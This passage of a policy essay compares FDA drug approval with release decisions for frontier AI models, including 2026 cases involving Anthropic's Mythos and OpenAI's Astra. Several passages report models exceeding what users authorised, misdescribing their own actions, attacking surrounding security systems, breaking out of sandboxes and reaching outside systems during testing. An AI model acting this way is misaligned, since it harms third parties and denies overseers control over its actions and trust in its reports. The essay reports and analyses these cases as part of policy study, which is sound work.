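| Who decides | Federal health officials | National authority, which the Commission can overrule | The agency's own chief AI officer |

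The most serious gap is that neither rule requires officials to consider the alternatives, though they can. In the decision model, whether people already had a treatment mattered more than any other input. The flooded region might be able to borrow call handlers from its neighbours, or use older software that has passed its assessment. The rules could easily require applicants to say what people would otherwise use and why that isn't good enough.

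Neither exception requires anyone to check afterwards whether the system helped. A completed conformity assessment shows that the software meets the Act's requirements, but not that people in the flood were rescued sooner. Accelerated approval does require a confirmatory trial, though companies have often been slow to run it.

### The American argument over an "FDA for AI"

Both exceptions mainly concern AI with a particular use. The American debate of 2026 was about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. People had proposed licensing them for years, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recounts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed at a Senate hearing a new agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a government licence for wide deployment. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson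 replied that requiring approval before release would lead to technological stagnation.

In May 2026 the idea seemed to reach the White House. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared a planned system for vetting AI to FDA drug approval. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying that it might get in the way of America's lead over China (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

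The leaked draft had little in common with drug approval. Companies would have voluntarily given the government access to certain frontier models for 90 days before launch, and a clause barred reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. Hassett's comparison was misleading because the FDA's power comes from its ability to keep a drug off the market, and the order would have given nobody that power over AI models.

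Trump signed an order on AI's catastrophic risks on 2 June. A month later his outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the *Financial Times* that "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He objected to a central agency that would make companies hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model. Weeks earlier, though no law required companies to seek permission for a release, the government had forced Anthropic to pull a version of Mythos and had paused an OpenAI launch.

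On 4 August the White House met staff from large technology companies to discuss a voluntary framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people as saying that the framework would not apply to models with open weights, meaning that the numbers that make them work are published and anyone can copy and run them. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The public therefore couldn't tell what evidence reviewers would require, or whether an urgent need would change that requirement.

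The reported exemption for open models has a practical basis, since they were less capable than the best American models. But a developer can't recall a model after others have copied it. A threshold based on capability would exempt the weaker open models but not a dangerous one.

Krishnan's worry about delay matters more for some users than for others. If every new model had to wait 90 days, users would always be 90 days behind where they would otherwise be. That is a small loss for somebody drafting letters, but possibly a large one for a hospital under attack from criminals with a newer model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, predicted in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and he wanted to strengthen American systems first. His argument supports getting a capable model to defenders quickly, but it doesn't show that everyone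 else should have the model at the same time.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. It argues that FDA methods work best on applications with a particular use, which can be tested for safety and effectiveness. The general model underlying an application is much harder to test, because nobody can list in advance all the harm it might do.

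That division seems right. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis has a defined use, a known group of patients and a benefit that researchers can measure against the care those patients would otherwise get. The medical criteria on severity, alternatives and the number of patients apply unchanged to a product like this.

AI policy neglects benefit more often than any other criterion. The AI Now Institute points out that policymakers have concentrated on harm and seldom ask whether a system does what its maker claims. The FDA requires evidence of both safety and benefit, because a regulator can't tell whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefits. Drug companies also learned much more about their own products because they couldn't sell them without evidence. If regulators excuse an AI product from evaluation, they lose some of that knowledge as well as some safety.

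A patient who takes a drug is usually the person who needs it, but an organisation that buys an AI system, even for a defined use, often uses it on other people. When an employer buys hiring software, for example, the software's mistakes affect applicants. Officials considering an exception for such software should therefore ask about the applicants' need, which faster hiring may do little to meet.

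### Criteria that need a substitute

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined licences for frontier models. They concluded that simply copying drug approval would work badly because the product is hard to define, many possible harms have no known probability, harm can spread beyond the user, and several organisations may share the work of building and deploying one system. They didn't rule out the idea, since better tests and experience with other AI rules might overcome some of these problems.

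Regulators approve a drug for the uses on its label, but a general AI model can be used for almost anything, so they would need a substitute for that defined use. They could judge an early release by a specific purpose, such as finding flaws in hospital software, and test separately for dangerous abilities. Drug labels don't strictly limit use either, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. But that requires a doctor's decision, while a chatbot's user can change its purpose by typing a new request.

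Tests for dangerous abilities also give less assurance than a drug trial of the same size, because attackers reword a request until it works, whereas patients don't try to bring on a drug's side effects. If testers make 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on its failure rate for requests of that kind. At that rate, somebody who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker may also think of a kind of request that the testers never tried.

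Regulators would also need a substitute for a known patient population, and limiting the number of users isn't enough. Suppose one member of the public in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. Admitting 1,000 random people instead of a million reduces the expected benefit and the expected number of attackers by the same proportion, so the balance between them stays the same, though developers could learn from the smaller group first. If they instead admit 1,000 security engineers whose identities they have checked, and only one such engineer in ten million would misuse the model, the expected number of attackers is a hundred times lower than with 1,000 random people. The benefit may also be greater, because these engineers can repair the flaws.

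AI rules can more easily find a substitute for the stable product that drug regulation relies on. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer may change an AI model every few weeks. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance that lets makers of AI medical devices agree with the agency in advance on certain changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA's October draft on gene editing takes a similar approach. This works if the maker can say what will change. A new general model may have abilities that its developer didn't plan, so the developer should probably repeat the tests for dangerous abilities on each new model.

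The AI Now Institute suggests looking to financial regulation instead of the FDA for ways to address harm that could affect many applications at once. Bank regulators don't approve every loan, but they watch for failures that could spread through the whole system. If thousands of hospitals and companies build on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once, even if each application passed its own test, so somebody also has to examine the shared model. At a minimum, the institute wants clear documentation of the base model and its training data, because application makers can't properly evaluate their own products without it.

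Early release is easier to defend when a model runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can quickly withdraw it. This holds only if somebody watches for harm and has agreed beforehand when to stop. Even then, withdrawing the model can't undo what people have already done with it, such as stealing medical records.

### Consent, open weights and an independent judge

Risks to third parties are harder to contain when releasing a general AI model than when treating a few closely monitored patients. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the model's release, nor did its patients, and no regulator can ask everyone who might be attacked for consent. Public consultation and a right of appeal can give some protection to people whom an agency assesses with AI, but a chief AI officer can waive these safeguards, and they don't protect victims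 of a cyberattack.

Open weights have no good medical counterpart. The nearest is a treatment like the gene therapy Elevidys, which stays in a patient's body, but the FDA could still stop its maker, Sarepta, from treating new patients. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can stop new people from using the model, even if evidence of harm emerges later. The case for early release therefore has to rest almost entirely on evidence gathered beforehand, and no regulator has said how much would be enough.

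Frontier models in the United States also have no independent judge. Görgen's strongest objection to the leaked May draft is that it gave the testing to the National Security Agency, a secret intelligence service that exists to protect the United States, not a model's users elsewhere. The Commerce Department has a civilian testing centre, which announced agreements with three companies on 5 May and then deleted the details from its website within days. Intelligence staff may well be the best people to judge a model's hacking abilities, but they can't publish their reasons, so patients' groups, foreign governments and rival scientists can't challenge their conclusions.

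Görgen makes the FDA sound more independent than it was during the pandemic. Company fees also pay for much of its reviewing, and the AI Now Institute warns against copying that funding model, which gives companies influence over the agency that reviews their products. Even so, outsiders could correct the FDA commissioner's claim about convalescent plasma because the study's figures were public, and anyone can read what Woodcock and Unger wrote about eteplirsen.

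Doctors and insurers can also refuse a drug after regulators approve it, as Medicare did when it declined to pay for aducanumab outside trials. Insurers and large buyers could likewise refuse to cover or buy an AI system that lacks evidence of benefit. The AI Now Institute thinks this check, which is still immature in AI, deserves much more attention. Such refusals would not restrain a developer that gives its model away.

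## Early access to frontier AI models

Frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to release their models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held a model back, and the reasons they gave show how they weigh need against risk.

| Model | Decision | Who got access | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April: no general release | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more | The public can use a successor with strict safeguards; vetted organisations can use one with fewer |
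| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September: general release, but the model refuses advanced hacking requests | The public; a small group of testers for advanced security work | OpenAI has released a stronger version, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September: OpenAI cancelled the planned October release | No public access | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead, in November |

### Claude Mythos Preview

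Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not release the model to the public. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explained that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. This ability could help software makers repair their products or help criminals break into them. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation.

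Mythos Preview's most worrying new skill was writing exploits. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to test results quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison notes that a company also gets publicity by calling its own product too dangerous to sell, but he thought the caution was justified. Epoch AI, a research group outside Anthropic, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit writing.

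Anthropic's rules did not require it to withhold the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and the company judged those risks to be low. Anthropic's staff had been working with an early version since 24 February, so the decision did not keep the model out of use.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from Anthropic in late May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the suspected flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent deserved the rating.

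By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious open-source flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that so few had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it while it withheld the details. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for both the unfixed flaws and the withheld details, because the industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

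That excuse has weakened with time. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws of all severities reported by 2 November on its public dashboard, and 629 patched, about one in eight. Even if maintainers made all those repairs after the April announcement, they would need another four years to patch the rest at the same pace. Some reports may be mistaken and some repairs may have gone uncounted, so the real backlog is probably smaller. The dashboard also includes flaws found with other Claude models.

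Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access on 2 June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, to the general public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Just 18 days earlier, on 22 May, the company had reached a different assessment, writing that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. In the system card for the new models, Anthropic called its hacking safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. That may well be true, but Anthropic decided that the safeguards were good enough while also wanting to sell the model.

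The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. They share one underlying model, and organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). When Fable blocks a hacking or biology request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it. The UK's AI Security Institute and two other outside groups tested the model before release.

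### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI held back

On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached this level, making it the company's first Critical model. In tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protective barriers and ran commands on the underlying computer.

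OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, after delaying parts of its development for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and separate programs check what users ask for and what the model does. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, but a wider programme for defenders was to follow. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

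Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone making ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, though the separate programs should stop many of those attempts.

OpenAI's stated test was whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI did not estimate how much users would lose by staying with GPT-5.6 Sol for a few more months, though accelerated approval requires a similar comparison for drugs.

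OpenAI also said Astra was its best model yet at staying within its instructions. In 56 per cent of runs of one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests were different, so both results can be right. The public would have had too favourable an impression of Astra if it had seen only OpenAI's figures.

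The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed OpenAI's internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* suggests that this improvement and the failures were connected, because a model trained to push through obstacles may treat a limit on its permission as another obstacle.

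This was probably the easiest of the three decisions. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so they would lose only the improvement between two versions, and only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it cancelled 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### A head start for defenders

The best argument for early access is that defenders need the tools before attackers get them. Anthropic expected that many companies would soon build models like Mythos Preview, and that almost anyone might then be able to exploit flawed software cheaply. It was right about the speed, since OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By November even GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, had the same rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила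 флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

Early access gives defenders a useful head start only if the model is not released to everyone at the same time and defenders repair the flaws they find. Mozilla could make repairs because it employs people to work on Firefox. Some open-source maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Finding flaws even faster would not have given them the people they needed to write and check repairs. At the launch, Anthropic gave open-source security groups $4 million, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Giving more money and fewer credits might have led to more repairs.

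An older model would probably have been enough for much of the work. Anthropic said in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, and that customers had used one of them, Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 in three weeks. But Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview found many flaws that Opus 4.6 had missed, so the newer model did meet a need.

The gap between models has since narrowed. In a test on 1,829 flaws that were already public, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent, a difference of about 150 flaws. One of these could let an attacker into a hospital, but a defender who has not yet dealt with the 1,487 flaws that Opus 5.5 found gains little from the stronger model.

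A restricted model can also help with what defenders need most without providing everything attackers need. Both need to find flaws, but attackers then have to exploit them, while defenders have to fix them and mainly want an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. In September, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code while blocking riskier requests. This separation is imperfect because criminals can also search open-source code, and may write the exploit with another model or by hand.

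The people at risk are mostly outsiders. If a partner's account is stolen, the victims may be hospitals or banks that have never heard of Project Glasswing. Even if the company closes the account within minutes, it can't take back an exploit that someone has already copied. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) says that by the end of April there were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in an incident involving an outside vendor, and that Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained what went wrong.

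### Staged access and open weights

Anthropic could correct its mistakes because Mythos ran on computers the company controlled. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If they are not, it can tighten them for every user the same day.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses the model and how. Users don't have to prove who they are, and they can leave out the programs that screen requests, because those programs run separately from the model. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which usually costs very little compared with building it.

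Open weights have advantages for defenders. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer might never pass a company's vetting, and a bank may not want to send its code to an American company. With their own copy of a model, they need nobody's permission to use it, and no company can take it away. The case for publishing weights is strongest when attackers can already get the same hacking abilities elsewhere, because publication then adds little danger. For a frontier model, a few months of staged access could supply some of the evidence a developer needs before publishing the weights.

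Staged access can still last too long. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks harmless, for nine months. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi considers that caution reasonable because nobody yet knew what such a model would do, and sees a more definite danger in Mythos. A company that restricts access should say what result would lead it to widen access. Otherwise, a temporary limit can become permanent, with access reserved for the company's chosen partners.

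### Rivals who would release anyway

Developers often argue that if they hold a model back, a less careful rival will release one like it. The world would then face the same danger, and the careful company would lose both influence and customers.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because a rival's release reduces the benefits of releasing early as well as the harm. Suppose that releasing a model would let attackers carry out 50 more serious attacks a month and help defenders prevent 30. Releasing it six months early would cause a net increase of 120 attacks. If a rival will release an equally capable model in two months regardless, the net increase is only 40, but releasing early is still a mistake.

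The case for early release changes if the company's model would take users away from a more dangerous one. A carefully monitored model that many security teams choose over an unmonitored rival could do good even if it carries some risk. But a company making this claim should be able to name the rival and explain why users would switch. Criminals presumably wouldn't switch, because they would prefer the model that refuses less.

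Company policies nevertheless leave room for the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

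If every company has such a clause, each can cite the others to justify using it. A drug company that waits for its trial doesn't have this problem, because the FDA makes its competitors wait too.

In 2026 both companies were more careful than the argument suggests. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1. Competition may still have influenced release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, as Bloomberg noted, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the timing.

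The thresholds also leave much to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the November model should not have triggered Anthropic's stricter threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what test result would have. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether a company is following its rule or adjusting the rule to fit a release it already wants.

### Lives lost to delay

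About 62 million people die each year. If AI can help researchers cure diseases sooner, every month of delay in access to it may lead to more deaths. Nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay, as is also the case when regulators approve a drug too late.

The number of lives lost by delaying a model's release depends on how much better it is than the one researchers already have. Suppose the new model makes medical research 10 per cent faster. Holding it back for two months then sets progress back by about six days, since the researchers keep working in the meantime. If the research would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, reaching that point six days late means about 16,000 more deaths. That is far fewer than two months of deaths, but still a heavy loss for a seemingly minor delay. The figure relies on the generous assumption that trials, factories and clinics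 would all move faster along with the research, when every drug that AI helps to discover still has to be tested in patients.

Such a loss would justify giving medical researchers the model before everyone else. But knowledge used to design a vaccine can also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, so a laboratory that can't get vetted access has to use the older model. For these laboratories, faster vetting would do more good than looser safeguards for the public.

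The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much larger claim about delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die of something unless medicine improves enormously. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

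1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks when to launch, which is a more useful question, because safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. A simplified version of the trade-off shows how it works. If a share d of people dies each year and the chance of catastrophe is p, another year's wait is better for people now alive when it lowers p by more than about

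d × (1 − p)

With 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people, d is about 0.75 per cent. If p is 20 per cent, a year of safety work is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. That isn't a demanding condition when researchers are making progress. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before full use. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

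Several of his assumptions are open to challenge. The longest lives in his calculation depend on superintelligence ending ageing, and nobody knows whether it could. He also deliberately counts only people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify waiting.

The old and the young also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, so with p at 20 per cent she gains from waiting only if the risk falls by four points. A ten-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.01 per cent chance, and gains if the risk falls by a hundredth of a point. A surgeon can ask a patient which risk she prefers, but nobody can ask eight billion people, and those who would rather wait can't opt out.

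Even if Bostrom is right, his argument has little bearing on any release decision made in 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra was not going to end ageing, and keeping it from the public for two months would not necessarily have delayed superintelligence, because OpenAI could keep using and improving the underlying model.

### The case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing the development of the most capable models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

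Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, accepting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. A company can take that step without waiting for its competitors. Slowing down requires an agreement, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Amodei therefore takes the argument about rivals seriously but concludes that companies should remove the pressure to race instead of giving in to it.

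He and Bostrom disagree most about where the danger starts. A pause just before full use protects people only if developers can contain a powerful model while they test it. In 2026, models under test at both companies got into outside organisations' systems, so testing can harm third parties who never agreed to it. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

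Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one. In a risk report, Anthropic described using Mythos Preview heavily for programming and generating data while the public had no access to it. Thezvi cites an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models, that by November AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast. If that is roughly right, a company can hold back every dangerous product and still speed up the development that worries Amodei. Limits on release protect the public from misuse of a finished model, but slowing development would also require limits on training and internal use.
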